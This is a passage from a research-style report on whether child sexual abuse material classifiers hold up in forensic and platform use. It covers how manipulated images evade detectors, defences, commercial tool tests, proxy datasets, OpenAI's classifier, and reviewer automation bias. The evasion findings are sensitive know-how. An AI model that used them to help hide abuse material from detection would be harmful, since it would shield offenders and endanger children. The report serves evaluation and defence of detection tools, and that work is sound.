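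Combining two detectors caught 91% of the manipulated explicit images. To evade the combination, a single altered image has to fool both detectors. Croce and colleagues attacked each detector separately and counted the combination as evaded whenever both attacks succeeded, even if the two attacks altered the image differently. The true detection rate against these attacks may therefore be higher than 91%.

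The combination makes false alarms easier to induce, because an attacker has to fool only one of the detectors to get a harmless picture flagged. Even with no manipulation, it would flag about 20,800 harmless images on the example device, compared with about 3,600 for the existing detector alone. A laboratory could accept that if a person reviews every flagged file, since viewing them all would take less than a day.

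These results assume an attacker who knows the underlying model but not the rest of the detector. When Croce and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the existing detector, that detector missed every manipulated explicit image. They describe the combined detector as a proof of concept. They kept the pool of labelled pictures small because storing more explicit images on their servers would have been a problem.

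Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered images more than it did in this experiment. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% on unaltered images, which was 8.5 percentage points below ordinary models of the same design. If the ordinary models got every manipulated image wrong, the adversarially trained models would give more correct answers only when more than about 15% of the images had been manipulated.

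The break-even point differs more than tenfold between the two studies, partly because ImageNet models have far more categories. A laboratory cannot know beforehand which result its classifier will resemble. Bunzel found that research papers rarely state how well an ordinary version of the model performs, so readers cannot tell how much performance is lost through hardening. A laboratory considering a hardened product should ask the vendor for the recall and false-alarm rate of the hardened and ordinary versions on the same unaltered images.

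### Cleaning images before classification

Another approach, called adversarial purification, leaves the classifier unchanged and processes each image first to remove possible manipulation. It could suit a laboratory that cannot retrain a vendor's model, but the evidence for it is limited. According to *NAPPure* (2025), researchers have mainly tested such methods against attacks that add small amounts to pixel values, and have not fully examined other kinds of change.

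Cleaning also tends to work less well when the attacker knows about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on pictures of online shop pages, a very different task from finding abuse material. Two simple cleaning steps each kept accuracy at about 40% when attackers did not know about them, but accuracy fell to 8% with one step and 12% with the other when attackers did. *MANI-Pure* (2025) tests a more elaborate method more fairly, using attacks that take the defence into account, but its test images were 512 small and 1,000 larger pictures from general collections.

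Cleaning can remove real detail along with any manipulation, so a laboratory that uses it should also keep the original file's score. If the software flags a file when either the original or the cleaned copy passes the threshold, cleaning cannot cause it to miss anything it would otherwise have found. However, this rule produces more false alarms, as with Croce and colleagues' combined detector.

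### From explicit images to abuse images

Public collections of explicit images let researchers test defences without handling CSAM, but they do not test whether a model can tell a child from an adult. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) suggests that this gap is serious. It examined whether developers could stop image generators from producing abuse material by removing pictures of children from the training data. The researchers used pictures of children wearing glasses as a lawful stand-in for CSAM. Even the best detection methods missed too many children for the filtering to work well, and human raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child.

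A detector could therefore resist attempts to disguise nudity and still misjudge the age of the person in the picture. None of the defence experiments measured whether manipulation makes that judgement worse. A body with lawful access to CSAM, such as the UK government unit that develops tools with CAID images, would have to repeat the tests on abuse material to find out.

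## Tests of forensic products and abuse-material classifiers

The defence experiments used research models with public designs, but many laboratories rely on commercial products whose vendors keep the designs secret. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (Sanna, Regano and colleagues, 2024) reports an early independent test of such products at the University of Cagliari. The researchers tested the only two forensic suites they knew of that used AI to analyse pictures.

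### Commercial tools and unusual pictures

The researchers tested one product on nudity and the other on face recognition. The nudity test used 200 lawful images in four groups of 50: real sex scenes, scenes with adult performers who look like teenagers, drawn sexual scenes, and clothes printed with naked bodies. The 200 images for face recognition included film actors, AI-generated deepfakes of the same actors, and people before and after surgery that changed their appearance.

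The nudity detector missed some explicit images and flagged some harmless ones. The face search missed some pictures of the person being sought and returned some of other people. The explicit images that the software missed were similar in content, lighting and contrast to those it found, and the researchers could not work out why it had treated them differently. An examiner would also struggle to predict which files a tool will miss.

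These pictures were unusual, but the researchers did not alter any of them to mislead the software. The study therefore measures ordinary robustness, meaning how well a tool performs on pictures unlike its training examples. Sanna and colleagues conclude that offenders could develop ways to hide files from such tools. The Cagliari results do not show this, though the experiments on research models make it plausible. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment in which Aditya, Grzonkowski and Lekhac evaded a commercial forensic classifier with manipulated images, although the version they tested is no longer available.

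The Cagliari test was also small. If a tool finds 45 of 50 images, its true detection rate for images of that kind could be from about 78% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the images were video frames, and frames from the same video resemble each other.

The nudity set had too few harmless pictures to give a useful false-alarm rate. The researchers did come across false alarms in a separate test, in which they sent pictures through a chat app and then examined the phone. The software flagged some of the stock pictures already on the phone, including one of grapes that it labelled as drugs. A test set of only chosen examples would not reveal such errors.

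Sanna and colleagues conclude that human experts must still check all of a tool's results. They also suggest that vendors let outsiders test a closed copy of the model, then retrain it on the failures. This would help laboratories, which can rarely look inside the products they buy. But a platform open to everyone would let offenders practise on it too, so vendors would need to restrict access to vetted testers.

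### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Because the Cagliari images were lawful, tests on them could not measure how well a tool recognises abuse. Gutfeter and colleagues had access to real abuse images through Dyżurnet, the team at the Polish research institute NASK that handles public reports of illegal content. Their best model had an accuracy of 90.17%, which is not the same as the share of abuse images it finds.

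The figure measures how well the model separates explicit images from other images, whatever the age of the people in them. The planned system also needs an age-estimation model to identify CSAM. If each model classified 90% of abuse images correctly and their errors were unrelated, the complete system would find 81% of those images.

The mix of test images also affects how the accuracy figure should be interpreted. Of the 7,688 images, 4,918 were explicit, so a program that labelled everything explicit would score 64%. An accuracy of 90.17% means about 756 errors, but it doesn't show how many were missed explicit images and how many were false alarms. If all were missed explicit images, recall would be 84.6% and there would be no false alarms. If all were false alarms, recall would be 100%, but the model would wrongly flag 27.3% of the other images.

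The non-explicit images were unusually hard to classify because people had reported most of them to the hotline as suspicious. Nearly half contained nudity or mild erotic content. On a public collection of everyday photographs, the same model classified 99.2% of images correctly. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,600 of the 199,800 harmless images on the earlier example device, compared with about 54,500 at a false-alarm rate of 27.3%. A suspect's device may hold a large collection of adult pornography or hardly any, so neither rate reliably predicts how many harmless images the model would flag on it.

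An average can also hide poor results for some victims. Girls made up about 45% of the people annotators outlined in the images, and boys only 3%. The researchers made sure every test round included both sexes, but the overall accuracy depends very little on how well the model handles images of boys.

To avoid inflating the score, the researchers trained and tested the model ten times on different divisions of the images and removed near-duplicates, which often showed the same person in different clothes. If near-duplicates had remained, the model could have scored well by recognising images that closely resembled those in its training data.

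Their most useful result for a laboratory is that the model's accuracy on the hotline's images fell from 89.57% to 70.99% when they trained it only on adult pornography and everyday photographs. That is just seven points above the program that labels everything explicit. The same change raised the model's accuracy on a public test set of adult pornography from 74.47% to 79.41%, so a developer who had only that test set would have thought the model had improved.

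### Newer results on police images

*Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent design on 2,138 images held by Brazil's Federal Police, of which 836 were CSAM. The design uses seven existing models to analyse features such as nudity, body pose, objects, rooms and age. A small final model, trained on some of the police images, combines the seven outputs into a decision about abuse.

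The paper's headline result is a balanced accuracy of 91.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless images that the tool leaves unflagged, so a program that flags everything scores only 50%. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven models and kept the one that did best on a set of validation images. The best of 127 scores is likely to be partly due to luck. On images not used to choose the combination, balanced accuracy was 87.0%, with a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 82.9%.

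Those figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless images. On the example device, it would find 168 of the 200 relevant images and flag about 20,000 harmless ones, for a precision below 1%. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, because many files on a typical device are easier to classify than the test images. The recall figure is uncertain because the final test contained only about 170 abuse images.

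The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. A general-purpose image model had a slightly lower balanced accuracy, 86.1%, but higher recall, 86.5%. On the example device, it would find five more relevant images than the combination but raise roughly 8,600 more false alarms. A laboratory with staff to review them might reasonably prefer the general-purpose model.

Detection has improved since the first tools. On the same police collection, an early nudity detector found 41% of the abuse images and a 2018 model by Macedo and colleagues found 65%. Ernesto and colleagues' model averaged 87.5% over repeated divisions of the data, with better precision than either. Part of the gain may come from training the final model on images from the same collection, which was not done for the two earlier tools.

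The collection is also a weak test of whether a model can tell a child from an adult. It contains only 286 images of adult pornography, so nudity is a strong clue that an image shows abuse. A final model trained only on the nudity model's output reached a balanced accuracy of 90.5% on the validation images. Ernesto and colleagues warn that the make-up of the collection may favour nudity detection, so the same model could do much worse on a device full of adult pornography.

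All of these results come from images that nobody had altered to mislead the model. A laboratory can use them to better estimate ordinary error on real abuse material, but not to estimate how well a model resists manipulation.

### A second signal from file paths

*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of manipulation on a classifier that scores file paths (file and folder names) instead of pictures. The researchers, from Microsoft and the nonprofit Project VIC International, used 1,010,000 real paths from 55,312 storage systems. They put all of each system's paths in either the training set or the test set, so the model could not perform well by recognising one owner's habits.

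The best model had a precision of 0.938 and a recall of 0.943, but the category it detected was broader than CSAM. Of the 292,552 paths that counted as relevant, only 33,901 (less than 12%) belonged to files that Project VIC had labelled as CSAM. Most of the others belonged to exploitative material or to images of people whose age was hard to judge. The model's recall for the CSAM files alone may therefore differ from 0.943.

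Relevant paths also made up 29% of the test data, a far higher share than on most devices. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, precision would be under 4% on the example device, where one file in a thousand is relevant.

The researchers tested false alarms separately, on more than 100,000 harmless file paths from public web pages. At the ordinary threshold, the model wrongly flagged 3% of Windows paths and 24% of Linux paths. A higher threshold cut these rates to 0.5% and 2%. The researchers assume that recall would remain good at the higher threshold but give no figure. A laboratory would have to measure recall and false alarms at the same threshold before using the tool.

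To test robustness, Pereira and colleagues altered the paths of relevant files to imitate an owner who wanted to avoid detection but could not see the model's output. The best model's recall fell but stayed above 0.80 even in the harshest test. This is encouraging, though the scores of some individual paths dropped sharply, which the average does not show. The test also did not cover an owner who could try changes on the model and learn from its output.

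A path classifier is useful alongside an image classifier because the two examine different evidence, the file's path and the picture's pixels. Changing one doesn't change the other, so someone who wants to hide a file from both tools has to defeat each one separately. The path classifier can also score videos and documents without opening them.

If an image classifier misses 5% of relevant files, a path classifier misses 5.7%, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same file only about 0.3% of the time, or fewer than one of the 200 relevant files on the example device. The benefit is greater when someone has manipulated the pictures. In Croce and colleagues' attack tests, an existing detector flagged only 28% of manipulated explicit images. Adding a path classifier with a recall of 94.3% would raise the share found to about 96%. If the owner had also altered the paths and cut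 that classifier's recall to 80%, the share found would be about 86%.

These calculations combine results from different collections, and real errors are seldom completely unrelated, since the same file may be difficult for both tools. A laboratory can measure how often both miss the same file by running them on the same files and counting the relevant ones that neither flags.

The second tool also adds false alarms. If the image classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless files and the path classifier 2.5%, accepting a flag from either would produce about 9,000 false alarms on the example device, up from 3,996. Reviewers could start with the files that both tools flagged, as long as they also reviewed the rest.

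European researchers designed 4NSEEK, a forensic tool that merges the results of separate modules for file names, faces and ages, adult pornography, and sexual organs into a score from 0 to 9. In *Evaluating Performance of an Adult Pornography Classifier for Child Sexual Abuse Detection*, Al-Nabki, Fidalgo and colleagues (2020) tested the pornography module on 6,000 lawful images, half of them pornographic, and found an accuracy of 74%. The paper does not report the accuracy of the combined score, which an examiner would use. A module with modest accuracy can still help if it catches files that the others miss, but testing it alone cannot show whether it does.

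### Why researchers use substitutes

In many countries only police and other authorised bodies may hold abuse images, so most researchers cannot legally test a detector on them. Sharing a trained model is also risky, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training images from its parameters. Researchers therefore develop methods on related tasks with lawful data, such as detecting adult pornography or estimating age. In *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) call these "proxy tasks" and warn against evaluating a detector on them alone.

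One research team trained a model to recognise types of room, which can help police sort abuse images, and gave it five labelled photographs of each type for comparison. The model was correct about 69% of the time on a public test set, but its balanced accuracy was 43% when a Brazilian police agent ran it on 374 images from a police collection. Officers had already noticed that the bedrooms in the public photographs looked like pictures from a magazine.

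The model did better, with an accuracy of 63%, when the five examples of each type came from the police collection. The two measures differ slightly, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a few real examples can recover some of the lost performance without retraining on abuse images.

Tests that use substitutes for CSAM also cannot measure the most important error, which is failing to detect actual CSAM. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a screening program that its developers tested without any CSAM, so they could report its speed and false alarms but not its recall.

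Researchers also cannot assume that a public collection is lawful. Developers have trained nudity detectors on NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images from the internet. 404 Media reported in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found over 120 pictures of known or identified victims in the set. The centre also counted more than 250 academic works that had used or cited NudeNet, so many researchers may have held abuse images without knowing it.

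Pictures of children can be obtained more safely with consent. iTnews' *AFP, Monash Uni crowdsource images to train AI to detect child abuse* reported that the Australian Federal Police and Monash University asked adults to donate photographs from their own childhoods, with a target of at least 100,000. Such a collection could help test whether a tool recognises children in ordinary settings, which adult pornography cannot do. It would be of little use for testing how well the tool recognises abuse.

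### Testing on real holdings without releasing them

Researchers can avoid handling abuse images by sending their software to the organization that holds them. In the Brazilian studies, police officers ran the researchers' code on police computers, and the images never left police premises. Coelho and colleagues ran their experiments on abuse images only once, with the model that had done best on lawful data. They did this to spare the officers work, but it also prevented the researchers from tuning the model to the police images.

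Australian police have worked with the research agency CSIRO and Monash University on a more permanent arrangement called the Data Airlock. *The Data Airlock* (2022) describes it as infrastructure for building classifiers from restricted data, with CSAM as the main use. *Towards a responsible innovation*, a report by INTERPOL and the UN crime research institute UNICRI, explains that outside developers can have a model trained or tested on seized material and receive the results, while the material stays with its owner. Someone still needs to check what leaves the system, since a trained model could contain traces of the images.

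In Britain the government does some of this work itself. Coelho and colleagues state that the UK forbids anyone, even police, to train models on the Child Abuse Image Database. However, Police Professional's *AI to reduce the burden on child abuse Investigators* reports that the Home Office's grading algorithms were trained on a large subset of the database, and the government development unit's privacy notice also describes building tools with the database's images. Any ban evidently does not cover the government's own tools.

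The law may also open testing to more organisations. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent in April 2026, and some of its provisions took effect in June. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, published when the government announced the testing measures, says ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers. A UK Government policy paper says regulations could give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. The stated purpose is to check whether image generators can produce abuse material, so the defence may not cover a vendor's tests of a forensic classifier.

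Remote testing makes errors harder to understand. Gutfeter and colleagues received only aggregate results for the restricted images and could not look at the abuse images their model had missed. They could look at false alarms among lawful photographs, many of which showed people eating, and reduced these errors by adding more everyday pictures to the training data.

An authorised officer can fill part of this gap by examining the images for the researchers. The officer who did this for Ernesto and colleagues noticed that the nudity model placed girls in swimwear closer to adult pornography than it placed boys in swimwear. Family holiday photographs of girls may therefore cause more false alarms than those of boys, which the researchers could not have seen from the overall accuracy.

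Police could test resistance to manipulation in the same way. A program inside the secure system would alter copies of abuse images, run the detector on the originals and the copies, and release only the number of images detected in each set. Officers would need to check that the altered copies still clearly showed abuse, because it does not matter to an examiner if the detector misses an unrecognisable picture.

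## Evidence from classifiers in police and platform use

Police forces and online platforms run classifiers on real abuse material, which few of the researchers who ran the controlled experiments could do. The results that police and platforms publish mostly describe how much work a tool saves and how many of its alerts reviewers confirm, neither of which measures how many files the tool missed.

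### A South Korean police tool

In July 2026 South Korean police gave investigators nationwide a program that searches seized files for sexual exploitation material, a category that includes material showing adults. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that police developed it while investigating suspects who had hacked about 120,000 internet-connected cameras in homes and other places. The program looks for exposed bodies and gives each result as a probability. An investigator then decides whether the file is exploitation material, and the program drafts the evidence documents.

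Police said that reviewing 4,215 videos and writing up the results took 320 hours by the old method and 3 hours with the program. The videos contained 403 hours of footage. Three hours is about 2.6 seconds per video, and someone who spent all of it watching at normal speed would see less than 1% of the footage. Investigators must therefore have relied on the program to select what they viewed, so they could easily have missed an exploitative video that it scored too low.

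The time saving also combines two tasks, detection and paperwork, which the newspaper's report does not separate. Automatic paperwork would save time even if the program were poor at detection. The report also gives no accuracy figure or miss rate. If officers did review all 4,215 videos by hand, police may be able to calculate a miss rate by comparing the officers' list with the program's and counting the exploitative videos the program missed. That rate would measure ordinary error in one case, but it would measure resistance to manipulation only if someone had altered some of the videos and police knew which ones.

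### OpenAI's classifier

OpenAI announced a CSAM image classifier on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools and support*, and offers it free to vetted organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped design, train and evaluate the classifier. The results reported so far come from online services, not from examinations of seized devices.

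Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings to Fight Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48% and still catch about as many abusive ones. The company also said that images the new classifier flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

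The second finding follows from the first. Suppose the old tool flags 100 images, 20 of them abusive, for a precision of 20%. If the new tool flags 52 images and finds the same number of abusive ones, its precision is about 38%. Precision nearly doubles whatever the starting figure, so the two findings are not separate evidence.

Halving the number of images to review would help the people who have to look at them. But finding the same number of abusive images as the old tool shows only that the new tool has about the same recall, and Newsroom America does not report that recall. The comparison would look the same whether both tools found 20 of 22 abusive images or 20 of 200.

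Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results. At one of them, fal, which hosts AI image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The Uruguayan newspaper El Observador described this as 72% of alerts, which is misleading because precision across all alerts was probably lower. Images just above the threshold are less likely to be relevant than those with high scores. The remaining 28% of high-confidence flags were not necessarily all harmless, since a known abuse image would not count as new.

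At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. Of the three results, only this one measures recall, and it does not cover photographs.

OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document describing how developers built and tested a model and what its limits are. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (2026), Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues write that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, and they praise this one for its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. One of them, Camille François, is from ROOST, whose review software connects to the classifier, so their praise is not fully independent.

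The card's test data came from past cases, which OpenAI could use under controlled access through NCMEC. Real abuse images make a much better test than lawful substitutes, but the test set cannot include images that every tool and reviewer missed, because those images never became cases.

Adversarial testing appears in neither the card's section headings nor Newsroom America's summary of the announcement. OpenAI may have done such tests and described them under another heading, or kept the results private to avoid helping offenders. A laboratory considering the classifier should ask the company which alterations it tested and how much recall fell. In the meantime, vetting gives some protection by making it harder for an offender to submit altered pictures and learn from the scores.

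The card does explain why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It also calls for shared, independent benchmarks of CSAM detection tools. Such a benchmark would let laboratories compare products on the same images, but comparing their resistance to manipulation would require a separate set of altered files.

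### Why confirmed alerts cannot show evasion

Reviewers can confirm or reject only what the software flags. Suppose a platform's classifier flags 1,000 images in a month and reviewers confirm 720 of them as CSAM. Every situation in the table would produce that result.

| Relevant images flagged | Relevant images missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 | 80 | 72% | 90% |
| 720 | 720 | 72% | 50% |
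| 720 | 6,480 | 72% | 10% |

If offenders had manipulated thousands of images in the last row, the platform's alerts would look the same as in the first row, because a file that evades the classifier triggers no alert. The platform can estimate its misses only by checking unflagged files, for instance in a random sample.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the number of alerts halves, users may be uploading less abuse material or may have found a way to evade the tool, and a rise is just as ambiguous. ROOST cautions that figures from NCMEC and other hotlines reflect how much material organisations detect and report, not how much abuse takes place.

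Induced false alarms do produce alerts, and in the example they would be among the 280 images that reviewers rejected. But a reviewer normally marks a harmless picture as harmless and moves on. Unless someone investigates why the software flagged the picture, the record of an induced false alarm looks the same as that of an ordinary one.

### Looking for a documented case

The research literature appears to contain no documented case of a suspect manipulating files to mislead a police image classifier. The best guide to that literature is a review by Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, of work on anti-forensics, or methods that obstruct forensic analysis. They ran a full-text search of three scientific databases and narrowed the 12,853 results to 123 papers mainly about anti-forensics.

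Of the 123 papers that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 42 dealt with falsifying or manipulating data, 29 with hiding it, and only three with adversarial examples, meaning inputs altered to mislead a trained model. They found no papers on anti-forensics aimed at the use of AI in forensic work. They name CSAM classifiers as a reason for concern and consider the risk from adversarial examples "greatly underestimated".

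That is an expert judgement, because the review does not count how often suspects use any of these methods. The review also leaves out much of the relevant research. Schneider and colleagues finished their search in July 2024, before several of the experiments on perceptual hashes and explicit-image detectors came out. They also excluded papers that did not present their subject as a way to obstruct an investigation, which rules out most general research on how to mislead classifiers.

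The review covers research papers, not court judgments or police reports. Those records could include a case that no researcher has written about, and finding out would require a systematic search.

Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that manipulation does not happen. Suppose suspects had manipulated files in 50 cases and each case had a 1% chance of leading to a public report. The chance of no reports would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Someone who initially thought 50 such cases and none equally likely would still put the probability of 50 at about 38% after finding no reports. If each case had a 50% chance of leading to a report, finding none would be almost conclusive evidence against the 50 cases.

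The 1% is only an illustration, but the real chance is probably low because so much has to happen before anyone can report a case:

- Someone has to find the hidden file by another route, such as a victim's statement or a search of the same folder.
- Someone has to check how the classifier scored the file and notice that it missed it.
- An expert has to show that an alteration caused the low score, which is difficult without an unaltered copy of the picture.
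- Investigators need evidence that someone made the alteration in order to mislead the examination.

An examiner who has found an abuse image has little reason to take these steps, because the image is the evidence the case needs. A police force that took them might still withhold the result to avoid teaching other offenders.

The requirement of intent comes from how Schneider and colleagues define the field. They distinguish anti-forensics from technical challenges, which make an examination harder unintentionally. For example, a chat app that compresses every picture may lower a classifier's score for an abuse image without the sender intending it. Both can cause an examiner to miss a file, so a laboratory has to guard against both. But a prosecutor who wants to argue that a suspect tried to conceal evidence has to show that the interference was intentional.

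François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) write in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that developers provide little standardised information about how child safety models work or where they fail. This makes unusual failures harder to notice, because a laboratory that does not know how many files its classifier normally misses cannot tell when that number rises.

Reports of suspects manipulating files to mislead a classifier may be scarce partly because the practice is rare. It takes skill, and suspects have other ways to hide evidence. The small number of papers does not show how common it is, because it reflects what researchers chose to study rather than what suspects do. An expert witness therefore has no good basis for telling a court either that such manipulation is common or that it never happens.

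### AI-generated images

People can easily confuse the effect of image generators on police work with adversarial manipulation. A newly generated picture has no stored hash to match, and Business Standard gives this as a reason for using classifiers.

A case can take days longer without hash matching. If a suspect had generated 10,000 images on a home computer, none would have a grade in the national database, and officers could spend three days viewing them instead of the hour one British force needed for graded images. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* warns that offenders can make synthetic images without direct access to a victim and may work at greater scale and speed, which strains investigators' resources.

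NCMEC offers companies a hash list of known AI-generated CSAM, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. Such lists help identify images that circulate between offenders, but not images that a suspect generated and never shared.

Officers also have to work out whether a picture shows a real child who may need help. OpenAI says its classifier is the first widely available one with a separate signal for whether CSAM may be AI-generated. Investigators could use such a signal to look first for the children who appear to be real. But if the classifier wrongly marked a photograph as generated and the laboratory moved it down the queue, the search for that child would start later. A laboratory would need to measure how often this error occurs before using the signal to set the order of review.

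Generating an image differs from adversarial manipulation because the person who makes it may not be trying to mislead a detector. A hash tool finds no match for a newly generated image because its database holds no earlier version, so the missing match is not an error. A classifier can still flag the image if it resembles the training examples. If the classifier misses it because generated images look different from those examples, that is ordinary error, which developers can reduce by adding generated images to the training data.

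Laboratories can also measure that error with an ordinary test, in which an authorised body assembles generated abuse images, runs the classifier on them and counts how many it finds. The body would have to repeat the test as image generators change, but the result would be a fair estimate for similar images that nobody has altered to avoid detection. It would not apply to a generated image that someone has manipulated, which is as possible as manipulating a photograph.

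## Studies of the people who review the images

Someone who alters an abuse image to mislead a classifier usually wants to view it afterwards, so a person who opens the file will normally still recognise what it shows. This makes human review a strong check on evasion. An officer who opened the ten missed images on the earlier example device would probably recognise most of them, whether the software had missed them through ordinary error or manipulation. However, review helps only with files that someone opens, and only if reviewers judge the images reliably and don't simply accept the software's answer.

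### How well analysts agree

Human judgements also supply the labels that developers use to train and test classifiers. *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021) measured how consistent those judgements are. Five digital forensics analysts from one UK police force separately coded 100 files from closed cases, recording whether each file showed a child, the child's approximate age and the severity category. The analysis covered 99 of the files.

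The analysts agreed closely on severity, with a kappa of 0.91, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In one case, four analysts chose the most serious category and the fifth chose the least serious, which the researchers thought was probably a coding error. Even experienced analysts therefore occasionally mislabel a clear image.

The analysts agreed less well on age. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all estimates for each image are identical, was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.75). It rose to 0.73 when the calculation ignored consistent differences between analysts, such as one always guessing older. For the same set of images, one analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7. The highest and lowest estimates for an image typically differed by four to five years.

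These figures may understate the analysts' reliability in their normal work, where they decide only whether someone is under 18. A four-year disagreement about a young child doesn't affect that decision, but for someone who looks about 17 it can determine whether the image is illegal. Kloess and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which medical experts judged the ages of adult performers no better than laypeople did, and both groups did poorly. Human review is therefore a weaker check on images of older teenagers than of young children.

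The paper gives no agreement figure for whether a child was present. Its files all came from cases that ended in conviction, so they included few of the doubtful images that analysts see in practice. An earlier study by the same lead researcher, from 2019, tested more directly how reviewers separate legal from illegal images. Five police employees coded images in pairs, and the two coders in each pair agreed on 87% to 95% of them. If every image had one right answer and the coders made unrelated mistakes at the same rate, each coder would have been wrong about 3% to 7% of the time.

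If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier will score only 95%, while one that has learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher. The British rule that three reviewers must agree on an image removes many individual mistakes, but not those that reviewers tend to share. The analysts said they found it harder to judge boys and children from non-white ethnic groups, and one suggested this was because they saw fewer of them. One also described treating images as legal when in doubt. Labels may therefore understate abuse of these children and of older teenagers, and a classifier trained on such labels could learn to give similar images low scores.

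### What practitioners want from software

*A Practitioner Survey Exploring the Value of Forensic Tools, AI, Filtering* (Sanchez, Grajeda and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 106 people who investigate child abuse material. Most were digital forensic examiners, and 63 of the 100 who gave their experience had more than six years in the work. The survey predates many current tools.

Respondents valued software that narrows the search more than software that makes images less distressing to view. About 55% of those who answered rated child nudity detection very valuable in an image-processing tool, while no more than 18% gave that rating to any safer-viewing feature. Many felt their job required them to look at the material and confirm the software's results. Some pointed out that prosecutors and jurors have to see it too. One respondent said an examiner could look at only so much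 of it at a time.

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that practitioners worried more about false alarms than missed files. Examiners see every false alarm and seldom learn of a miss, which could explain such a concern. However, the respondents' ideal error rates for age estimation suggest the opposite, averaging about 14% for false positives and 11% for false negatives. Only about half of the participants answered these questions.

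It is also unclear what respondents meant by 14%. If they meant the share of harmless files that the software flags, the software would flag nearly 29,000 harmless files on the example device. If they meant the share of flagged files that are harmless, they were asking for 86% precision, which is far more demanding. The survey found that practitioners were not well versed in data science, so a manager who wants their views on a threshold should ask how many extra images they would open to find one more relevant one.

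### When the software gives a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In a sorted queue, a reviewer may open an image that manipulation has pushed down the list but dismiss it because of its low score. Radiology is a useful comparison because radiologists also search images that software has already assessed.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once alone and three times with what they believed was an AI system's result. The researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. In four of the 12, the false result was "normal" although the patient had lung cancer. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when they worked alone, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when they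 saw the false result. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each percentage comes from about 20 readings and is very uncertain.

In a larger experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from AI swayed inexperienced readers most, while very experienced readers rated the same number of scans unremarkable with AI as without it.

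People sometimes defer less to software than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that readers' odds of making a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first opinion from AI as after one from a person. Their scepticism also led them to dismiss a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly found.

A small tumour is much harder to see than most abuse, so the radiology figures probably overstate how often an officer would dismiss a clear abuse image. A face-matching experiment supports this. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then showed them the answer from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. When the system was wrong, people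 who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been certain. In abuse cases, the risk is therefore likely to be greater for images that people find ambiguous, such as those of older teenagers.

Overall, the system's help raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. But on the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its original level, depending on how long people saw the photographs. People changed their answers more often with two seconds to look than with ten, although the experiment did not show that the shorter time made them accept more of the system's errors. An officer who views 25,000 images in an eight-hour day has just over one second for each.

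Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score may help, but it does not fully solve the problem. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's prediction. Few changed their answers, perhaps because they had already committed to them or because they knew the program was right only 68% of the time. Hua and colleagues also had people answer first, but many still adopted the system's errors.

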